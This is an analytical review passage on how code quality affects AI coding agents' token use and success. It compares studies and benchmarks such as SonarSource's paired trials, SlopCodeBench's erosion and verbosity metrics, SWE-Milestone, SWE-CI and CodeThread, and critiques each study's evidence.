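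Trivedi and Schmitt then prepared 33 tasks, partly with the help of agents. One task is to make a service that launches computing jobs record the stage at which a launch failed. The task descriptions cover only external behaviour and name no files, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself. Thirteen tasks take the agent through a dense function or class, and 14 span several modules. The other six are controls, in parts of the code where the two versions are identical. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

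The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so tidiness made no real difference to success. But it seemed to reduce the work. On clean code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as less uncertainty about its edits.

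The evidence for the token saving is weak. Excluding the controls, the agent read fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 of 27 tasks and more in the other 11. If each task were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 44% of the time. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more. On the control tasks, where there should be no difference, the agent read 3.8% more on the clean side. SonarSource's *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, which promotes the study, says that "a handful" of tasks cost slightly more on clean code, which understates the 11. The drop in revisits is more consistent. It appeared in all six pairs, though its size ranged from 7% to 69%.

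The kind of tidying seems to matter more than the number of issues. Tasks that span several modules took 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code, while tasks in dense functions took 1.8% more. Trivedi and Schmitt compare commons-bcel, a Java library, with genie, the job-launching service. In commons-bcel, two functions each selected from many instructions in a block of several hundred lines. The clean version replaced each block with a short function that delegates to about ten named helpers, so the agent could search for the right name. It read 35% fewer tokens and edited 31% fewer lines. In genie, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent read 8% more tokens there because it had more places to look and none was easier to find.

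Comments might have distorted the comparison, because one clean version had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messy version. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four pairs and repeated the trials, five per version. In the pair with the 8,200-line difference, clean code had used 1.2% more input tokens than messy code. With the comments evened out, it used 18% fewer, or 13% fewer after an adjustment for file size. Another pair went from 1.3% more to 8.5% fewer. They still don't claim that the main result is too low, because they made many manual choices when evening out the comments and the trials vary so much.

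The equal pass rates come from one fairly capable agent that already passed more than nine tests in ten, so clean code had little room to help. Trivedi and Schmitt also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but dropped it because it passed too few tests for a useful comparison of effort. Clean code might affect success most when the successor is a weaker model.

### Weaker models break messy code more often

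In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues from CodeScene and Lund University tested models with a wider range of abilities. They took 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines, written to solve contest problems. Half had a CodeHealth score of at least 9, and the rest scored lower. Each model had to refactor the code, improving its structure without changing its behaviour. The researchers then ran the contest's tests to check whether the programs still worked.

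| Model | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

All five mid-sized open models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, which refactored only 1,000 of the files to save money, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It could still be real, since the data for Sonnet fit anything from a 7.1-point advantage for healthy code to a 1.6-point disadvantage. These results fit the invoicing example, where a scattered design mattered much less to a more capable successor.

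Claude Code also broke few files because it made only small changes. In more than 60% of the files that still worked, the CodeHealth score did not change, and the agent had mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout. Larger changes may explain part of the gap for the other models. Unhealthy code has more to repair, so a model that tries to repair it changes more and has more chances to break something, even if the code is no harder to understand.

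CodeHealth is a weak predictor for any single file. Borg and colleagues trained simple models to predict which refactorings would fail, using CodeHealth, length and perplexity (a measure of how surprising an AI model finds the text). CodeHealth contributed most, but the predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper found no clear trend for Claude Code, although Borg's research page says that higher CodeHealth lowers the risk "across all evaluated models".

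CodeScene's *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage*, by the company's founder, reports that messy code can increase token use by up to 50%, far more than Trivedi and Schmitt report. In one experiment, a mid-sized Qwen model wrote tests for 25,000 contest programs. For Java, the model used 45% more input tokens on the least healthy files than on nearly perfect ones. CodeScene was comparing different programs by different people, whereas SonarSource compared two versions of the same program. CodeScene says the pattern remains after controlling for length. The article ends with an offer to try the company's product.

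### Splitting up a 17,155-line file

Thoughtworks advises companies on how to build software but doesn't sell an analyser. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes an experiment by a Thoughtworks technologist on a program of about 150,000 lines that AI agents had written with almost no human review. All the code for reading and writing data was in a single file of 17,155 lines, full of repetition.

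An agent refactored this file in 15 steps. After each step, a fresh agent made the same small addition to the program, reported how much text it had read and written, and threw the change away. The runs are comparable because each fresh agent had no memory of the earlier ones, whereas a human programmer would have learned from each repetition.

The amount of text the agent had to read for the change fell by 83%, from about 160,000 tokens to 27,000. Almost none of this reduction came from removing repetition. The first six steps did that, and after them the agent was reading slightly more than at the start. The amount fell as later steps moved code into separate files, with the largest drop at the last step, which shrank the largest remaining file from 7,225 lines to 3,695. The total amount of code hardly changed. The article argues that splitting the file at random would have helped less,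 since the agent needs to know which piece to open, and that the early steps prepared for the later ones. That is plausible, but nobody tried splitting the original file straight away.

The agent's output rose from 1,705 tokens at the start to 2,113 at the end. Its running time rose from 342 to 454 seconds, perhaps because an overgrown store of temporary build files was slowing the tests. Each measurement comes from a single run, and the token counts are estimates from the agent's own report. In SonarSource's trials, the highest input token count among ten identical runs was typically 2.5 times the lowest. The overall fall here is nearly sixfold, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it, but the small changes between steps mean little.

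The refactoring used at most five million tokens, including those used to design the experiment and do some unrelated work. Each later change of this kind saves about 132,000 tokens, or about 40 cents. If all tokens cost the same, the savings cover the cost of the refactoring after at most 38 such changes.

### Does structure matter if rewriting is cheap?

Forty cents is much less than an hour of a programmer's time costs, and some people conclude that the old advice about tidy code no longer applies. They argue that an agent can read a messy file in seconds, and another agent can rewrite it if the mess becomes a problem. In Cunningham's terms, they think the interest on the debt is low and the team can repay all of it at any time.

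There is some support for this. The grocery delivery company Instacart says in a February 2026 post, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted refactoring economics*, that AI made one phase of a large code migration five to seven times faster. It estimates that this saved 300 to 350 engineering hours and made migrations possible that had been too tedious to justify. Borg reports that when Claude Code had access to CodeHealth scores as it worked, it removed every code smell from 52% of files, up from 5.7%, and about 95% still passed their tests. However, those files were short contest programs, and an agent that works towards a score may improve little else. SonarSource's pass rates also fit the argument, since the agent did as well on messy code as on clean code.

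Shore argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that producing code more cheaply still leaves more code to maintain. If a team writes twice as much code and each piece costs the same to maintain, its maintenance costs double. To keep the total level, the cost per piece has to fall by half. Willison (2026) quotes the general rule: "Three times as productive? One third the maintenance costs." In one of Shore's modelled scenarios, a team's productivity falls below its pre-AI level after 19 months. If the team then stops using the agent, it loses the speed but still has to maintain the extra code. Shore's argument is arithmetic and uses no data from real teams, and agents could meet the condition by making maintenance cheaper too.

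It is doubtful that they can do so unsupervised. In the Thoughtworks experiment, Claude proposed only refactorings that the prompt had pointed towards, and skipped the most valuable one until a person stepped in. The file had grown to 17,155 lines even though the program's normal development process included a refactoring step. Rewriting also requires a reliable way to check that the new code does what the old code did. Every experiment here had tests for that. Even Claude Code, which was very cautious, broke about one contest program in 20, and such errors would go unnoticed in a project with poor tests. People still have to read the code when something important goes wrong, which is one of Borg's reasons for keeping it readable.

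Lower token prices alone would not change the break-even point for the Thoughtworks refactoring. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the refactoring and the extra reading it prevents would both cost a tenth as much, so the break-even point would still be 38 changes. Delaying the cleanup becomes more attractive only if agents improve faster at rewriting messy code than at working in it. The case for delay also depends on whether the extra cost per change stays constant or grows as each change adds to the mess. Trivedi and Schmitt did not test this, since each of their trials began from the same code and ended after one task.

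## Benchmarks in which an agent extends its own code

Only a series of changes can show whether the problems caused by messy code grow from one change to the next. Several benchmarks therefore give an agent successive requests and make it build on its own earlier code. A precursor, MaintainCoder (2025), dealt with generating code that stays maintainable when the requirements change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) carries an agent's own code forward from one request to the next, and it counts MaintainCoder among the benchmarks that do not.

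### A code-search tool in five steps

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, which the researchers wrote by hand. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196, and each checkpoint is a specification for the next version of the same program. In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, a notation for simple text patterns.
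2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule can apply to only some of the languages.
3. It accepts patterns with placeholders. In `print($X)`, for example, `$X` stands for any single piece of code.
4. Rules can select code by its type, and the tool can fix what it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

A loop that treats each file as plain text is enough for the first two checkpoints. The third requires a parser, which works out the structure of the code, because the pattern `print($X)` has to match `print(f(a, g(b)))` as well as `print(1)`, and a regular expression can't reliably tell where nested brackets end. If the agent gave each kind of rule its own component, with all of them returning matches in the same form, it can add another component instead of having to restructure a single loop or add another branch to it. In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file()`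 had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop. The new languages at that checkpoint are also easy to add if the program keeps its languages in one list. Otherwise, the agent has to find every place that mentions Python.

The agent doesn't know what later specifications will require. The first one hints at support for more languages, since every rule can have a `languages` field even though "python" is the only value allowed. Nothing in it suggests that placeholders will be added, so a plain text search is a reasonable first version. The benchmark tests whether the agent can redesign its program as well as whether it planned ahead.

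Orlanski and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the agent makes these decisions. The specifications describe only what the program accepts and returns. They don't prescribe function names or modules, because those would reveal part of the design. The agent can't see the tests either, because they could also reveal it, so it has to work out unusual cases from the specification and its examples. The tests run the finished program from outside, so a program with any internal structure can pass.

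The agent keeps only its files from one checkpoint to the next, not the earlier conversation, so it has to understand the old design by reading the code. In the formula for latent quality, the remaining checkpoints are the modification tasks, and the successor is the same model without its memory. If the researchers replaced the code with a good solution after each checkpoint, the agent's early mistakes could not cause problems later.

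### How erosion and verbosity work

Besides running tests, Orlanski and colleagues compute two structural metrics after every checkpoint. Erosion measures how far a program's branching has piled up in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of source lines. The square root makes length count for less than branching. Erosion is then a share of the total mass:

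erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, so together they have 100. Erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

Suppose an agent splits the large function into four, each with a CC of 5 and 25 lines. Each has a mass of 25, no function exceeds the threshold, and erosion drops to 0. (An exact split would add three to the total CC, because every function's CC starts at one, but erosion would still be 0.) Erosion is 0 whether the four functions do separate jobs or are arbitrary slices that a reader has to put back together.

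High erosion can reflect real flaws in the code. In a problem called `forge`, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced this tool with its own loop. Seven options each had two nearly identical branches, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The function had grown to 240 lines, and its CC had risen from 13 to 92. A shared helper for reading options would have removed most of the repetition.

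Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines flagged as wasteful or found in duplicates) / (all lines of code)

A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once toward verbosity. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35. The flags come from 137 patterns that the researchers collected from agents' code, recommended practice and complaints on social media. One rule on the benchmark's website flags `a < b and b < c`, because Python also allows `a < b < c`. The longer form hardly affects the next programmer, but duplicates can matter more, because a later change may have to be made in every copy.

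*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) shows how easily agents can lower erosion by splitting functions. Whenever an agent changed its code, a program listed the changed functions with a CC above 6 for the agent to bring under the limit. A control group received the same instructions without the measurements. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, final erosion was almost 0 for both models with the list, compared with 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash in the control group.

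Chapados and colleagues then recalculated erosion, counting each function with a single caller as part of that caller. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference between the groups remained, so most of the improvement depended on counting single-use helpers as separate functions. The same three models' programs also had 14% to 21% less branching in total, so some of the code did become simpler. Trivedi and Schmitt found in one of their paired projects that single-use helpers can also be worth having.

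### Solve rates

SlopCodeBench reports three solve rates. A checkpoint is strictly solved if the program passes the checkpoint's tests and those from all earlier checkpoints. It is solved in isolation if the program passes the checkpoint's own tests, even if it fails earlier ones. The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example.

None of the 15 models in the May 2026 version of the paper solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. Newer models appear on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page. The table combines the two sources, with the leaderboard's scores as of November 2026:

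| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
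| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra strictly solved 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. This small gap may understate how much agents have improved at extending programs, because one early mistake can rule out strict success at every later checkpoint until the agent repairs it. Chapados and colleagues, who scored programs by the share of hidden tests they passed, describe SlopCodeBench as nearly saturated. Agents evidently pass most tests but seldom all of them.

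The low strict rates also partly reflect how Orlanski and colleagues built the benchmark. They dropped any problem that leading agents could solve in one go, and they left some requirements for the agent to infer. For instance, the third checkpoint of the code-search problem shows how to order several matches only through an example. The researchers checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they gave no scores for human programmers. A careful person might therefore fail in some of the same ways.

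As the programs grew, the core rate across the models in the paper fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

### Comparison with 473 human repositories

Programs might erode as they grow no matter who writes them, so Orlanski and colleagues computed both metrics for 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They measured the latest version of each repository and up to 30 earlier versions.

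| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' programs, all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and 0.37 in those with more than 10,000. Comparing the agents' code only with famous, carefully maintained projects therefore can't explain its high scores.

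But the human projects are mostly larger and older, and do different jobs. A small command-line program with many options may naturally have much of its branching in one place. A fairer comparison would use human-written solutions to the same 36 problems. High verbosity can also be a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its maintainers keep a separate implementation for each family of AI models despite the duplication.

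At least one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scores below the human average for verbosity (0.16 versus 0.19), but its erosion score of 0.56 is still well above the human average of 0.34. The leaderboard lists more rules for wasteful code than the paper does, which should, if anything, raise GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score.

The paper's comparison of growth rates is less convincing. Agents' erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, and the median human repository's rose by 0.005 per sampled commit (a saved set of changes). A checkpoint always adds a feature to a small program, while a sampled commit may follow months of work or a single correction in a project with a million lines. The same 100 untidy lines also shift the average much more in a small program. How often the metrics rose at all is a safer comparison. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories and 77% of the agents' runs. The gap was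 much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the repositories and 75.5% of the runs.

### Does cleaner code help at the next checkpoint?

The standard prompt told agents only to implement the specification and keep track of the software libraries they used. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid heavy nesting, trivial wrappers, oversized functions and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt listed most of the same faults and asked for a plan, then a simple working solution, then a cleanup.

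| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4, plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 25.0% |
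| GPT-5.5, standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5, plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 24.0% |

The anti-slop prompt reduced erosion by 34% to 58%. Kadam, by contrast, found that asking for quality led to more warnings from analysers. One likely reason for the difference is that the anti-slop prompt names several of the faults that erosion and verbosity measure. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse over the checkpoints. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from the first checkpoint to the last.

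Cleaner code did not bring more success. Strict rates stayed the same or fell by as much as 6.6 points, and isolated rates rose only for GPT-5.4. The prompts also made each checkpoint about 12% more expensive on average. Each row is a single run, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar pattern on the leaderboard. At extra-high effort, it wrote less eroded and less verbose code than at medium effort, but it cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

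Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint, though heavily eroded programs should do worse if erosion makes code harder to extend. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both the next pass rate (−0.212) and the cost of the next checkpoint (0.502, against 0.167 for erosion). Changing the erosion metric's threshold or the weight it gives to length didn't make it a useful predictor.

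These correlations could still hide an effect. An agent that leaves out error handling writes fewer branches and also fails more tests, which would make simple code look bad. The feedback experiment avoids this problem because Chapados and colleagues chose which runs received the measurements. In one group, the agent saw both the list of complex functions and a list of changed lines that its own tests never ran. This feedback nearly eliminated erosion on SlopCodeBench, but the share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint changed by −1.7 points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). Another of their analyses suggests that the feedback did slight harm.

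They offer two explanations: many failures come from misread specifications or missed cases, which simple code doesn't prevent, and the programs may be too small for structure to matter. They expect simpler code to help in codebases with millions of lines. That is possible, but for programs of SlopCodeBench's size, the evidence is against treating erosion as a measure of latent quality.

### SWE-Milestone: 98 steps in real projects

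In SlopCodeBench, agents write programs from scratch, whereas most professional programmers join an existing project. In *SWE-Milestone* (first called EvoClaw), Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents continue seven open-source projects in five programming languages.

An AI pipeline grouped each project's past commits into milestones, which are sets of changes that add one piece of functionality, and identified the dependencies between them. The benchmark has 98 milestones, and each changes 27 files on average. The agent receives a written specification for each milestone. As it completes milestones, it unlocks those that depend on them, and all its work stays in the project. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent keeps a summarised memory of its earlier work.

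The score combines new features with damage to old ones:

recall = required tests fixed / all required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a milestone requires 20 tests to start passing and the agent fixes 16 of them, its recall is 0.8. If it also breaks 12 old tests, its precision is 17/29, or 0.59, and its score is 0.68. If it breaks 100 instead, precision drops to 0.15 and the score to 0.25. An average milestone has more than 6,200 old tests, so 100 is under 2% of the total, and one bug in a widely used function could break them all. The score therefore depends heavily on how many tests happen to touch the same bug.

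Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 38.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest resolve rate, 13.4%. Deng and colleagues also gave agents each milestone separately, starting from the human developers' code, and leading models then scored over 80%. The difference was largest for scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% when it had to build on its own work. These models are now several releases old, so the comparison between the two conditions is more useful than the absolute scores.

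Most of the problems came from damage to old features. Agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate throughout a project, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them. In the later stages, a growing share of the problems were tests of earlier milestones that were already failing when the agent began. Some faults also stopped later tests from running. In an analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, faulty logic accounted for about 57% of the events in these chains of failures, ahead of missing components and unnecessary changes.

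This is better evidence about bugs than about structure. New features did not become steadily harder to add, as they should have if tangled code were the main obstacle. But agents did worse at new features than on separate milestones. A score above 80% requires an average recall of at least two thirds, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 56% when it built on its own code. The agents that did worst tended to edit the same files repeatedly without running tests, and more frequent testing might have caught many of their faults before the next milestone.

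### SWE-CI: many rounds towards a fixed target

In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent knows from the start what the code must eventually do. The benchmark contains 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, and the two versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents start from the older version and have at most 20 rounds to pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them.

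After each round, the code receives a value a. Let n be the number of tests it passes, n₀ the number that the old version passed and n* the number that the new human version passes. Then

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is lower

If the old version passed 100 tests and the new one passes 150, an agent at 125 scores 0.5 and an agent at 80 scores −0.2. The final EvoScore is a weighted average over N rounds:

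EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

When γ is above 1, later rounds count more toward the EvoScore. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both have an EvoScore of 0.6. With γ = 2, the first stays at 0.6 and the second rises to 0.77.

Chen and colleagues reason that maintainable code keeps working as it changes, so later rounds should show whether the code is maintainable. However, the tests of the newer version define the whole task from the beginning, so the rounds only divide it into steps and add no new requirements. The higher γ is, the closer EvoScore comes to the test result in the last round, so tangled code that passes every test by then can score very well.

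The researchers tested 20 models, and newer models from the same company always scored higher. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before, while two Claude Opus models managed more than half. Neither agent may run the tests, which makes breakages more likely. The paper reports that breakages became more frequent in later rounds for most models, but this was true of only 12 out of 20, which could easily be chance.

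On tasks that the agents solved, Chen and colleagues also compared the finished code with the human version. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the humans on Pylint, which mostly checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index and changed fewer lines than the humans. They conclude that AI code looks tidy but is complex underneath, and that the humans used their extra lines to improve the structure.

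Part of this has simpler explanations. The Maintainability Index falls when an agent adds code to existing functions instead of creating new ones. Adding code this way may be a real weakness, but the index alone isn't enough to establish that. The humans also did 233 days of work for many purposes, while the agents only had to make certain tests pass. And the programmer agent's instructions were to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope of its work. An agent that obeyed would write small patches and leave the surrounding structure alone, however good it was at design.

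### Harder tasks or worse code?

A success rate can fall over a series of changes because the code has become harder to work with or because the later tasks are harder. In the code-search problem, for example, automatic fixes are harder to implement than text search in any codebase. In SWE-CI, agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds, probably because they dealt with the easy requirements first, according to Chen and colleagues. More generally, Trivedi and Schmitt note that comparing different benchmark tasks mixes the difficulty of the task with the state of the code.

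SlopCodeBench's core rate fell from about 65% at the first checkpoint to about 35% at the last. The benchmark doesn't show how much of this decline was caused by the code agents inherited from earlier checkpoints, because each agent attempts the last checkpoint only from its own code. If agents started from a well-built program instead, a 35% pass rate at the last checkpoint would mean the inherited code did no harm, while 65% would mean it caused the entire decline. Running more models or adding more checkpoints would not resolve this.

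The isolated solve rate removes part of the problem by ignoring the old tests, but a bug from the second checkpoint can still break a feature at the fourth. Program size is also a complication, because even a tidy program gets longer with every feature, and length predicted later results better than erosion did.

SWE-Milestone comes closer to an answer because agents attempted the same milestones from both their own code and the human code, so task difficulty alone can't explain a fall from over 80% to 38%. But the human code differs from the agents' code in more than structure. It lacks the agents' accumulated bugs, and it fits the specifications, which an AI system wrote by studying the human changes. The agents' memory also differed between the conditions. In the middle of a project, an agent building on its own work typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when it attempted the same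 milestone in isolation, probably because it already knew the code.

A clean test has to give the same agent the same later request and change only the code it starts from. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) does this by running one request on human code, on agent code that passed its checks, and on agent code that nobody checked.

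## The same later task from two starting points

A paired experiment gives a successor the same modification task twice, once on an agent's code and once on human code. In the notation for latent quality, it measures

V(x_A, m, a) − V(x_H, m, a)

where x_A is the agent's code, x_H is human code for the same job, m is the later task and a is the successor.

Agent code can do worse because it is tangled, because it already fails some tests, or because it passes every test but behaves differently from the human code in a case that no test covers. Restructuring the code helps only with the tangles, so the cause of a difference matters as much as its size.

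The simplest experiments carry all of an agent's work forward, including its failures. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all three bugs long. Seven models attempted each bug twice, once with human fixes to the earlier bugs in place and once with their own. They solved 58.9% of the bugs when starting from the human code and 36.5% when starting from their own. On the first bug, where both runs start from identical code, there was almost no gap. On the third, GPT-5.5 solved 75.9% from human code and 28.2% from its own.

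Two design choices favour the human starting code. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half of the bugs when starting from human code. The human code also included the tests developers had written for the earlier fixes.

About half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same model had solved when it started from human code. Where the researchers could trace such a failure to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier, with omissions outnumbering excessive edits by about nine to one. In one chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the issue named. A later test failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug. Failures like these come from unfinished work, so they are weak evidence of how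 well agents structure the code they do finish.

### CodeThread: write a function, then fix it

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, included agent code only if it passed the project's existing tests. Their framework, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the benchmark issue concerns, leaving their names and inputs. An AI model describes what the functions should do, and the agent writes them again.
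2. The agent receives the original benchmark issue. It works once from its own version of the functions and once from the original human version.

CodeThread keeps a task only if the agent's functions pass the tests that the human-written functions pass and still fail the tests for the issue. If the issue reports a bug and the agent happens to write the function without that bug, the agent has already solved the second step, so CodeThread drops the task. Of the 441 suitable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 remained, depending on the model.

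The full pool has 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. Each of four models attempted the second step once from each starting point. The table shows how much the resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when the models started from their own code. It covers only the 406 tasks that remained for all four models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
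|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of the changes amount to a single task, including every difference in the Multilingual row and Claude's gain on FeatBench. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs. Most of the 16 differences are no larger than that.

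The evidence is much firmer when all the tasks that remained for each model are pooled, which gives about 2,560 pairs of runs. The models solved the task in 53.2% of runs that started from human code and 48.1% of runs that started from their own, a gap of 5.1 points. In 454 pairs, only one run succeeded, and it started from human code in 292 of them and from agent code in 162. If authorship made no difference, chance would almost never produce such an uneven split. The gap ranged from 8.8 points for GLM 4.7 to 1.0 for GPT-5.

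Patel and colleagues then used logistic regression to look for features that distinguish the 292 pairs from the 162. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds of one outcome over another. They measured how far the agent's functions differed from the human ones in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of statements. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature makes no difference. The odds ratios for these differences lay between 0.92 and 1.03, and none was distinguishable from 1.

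Differences in behaviour did matter. An AI judge noted whether the agent's functions checked their inputs or handled errors differently from the human functions. Where they did, the odds that the agent had failed only on its own code were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). An increase of that size would raise a probability of 60% to 73%, for example. A second AI judge's labels gave a similar ratio, 1.70.

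In one Go program, the human-written function stores the time of the latest heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is still running. When there was no error, the agent's version returned without storing it. The existing tests still passed, but the next task needed that time, and the value was empty. In a TypeScript project, an agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the human-written version doesn't have, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. When the next task called for another option, the agent disabled that one too, and all nine new tests failed.

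Such cases explain only part of the gap. In 292 pairs, only the run from human code succeeded. The two versions of the functions had a real difference in 262 of these pairs, and the judge traced the later failure to that difference in 54 of the 262, about a fifth. Many of the other failures may be bad luck. In 162 pairs, only the run from human code failed. If bad luck is equally likely on both sides, it would also account for about 162 of the 292 failures on agent code. That leaves an excess of 130, and the 54 traced failures are about two fifths of it.

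The result for complexity is weaker evidence than it seems, because CodeThread leaves agents little to design. The functions' names, inputs and locations are fixed, and the descriptions can be very detailed. For `_cstack`, a function in the astronomy library astropy, the description sets out the implementation in four steps and names the helper functions to call. Two versions that follow such a description will have much the same structure. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for cyclomatic complexity that runs from 0.53 to 1.61.

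### SWE-Maintain: three changes in a row

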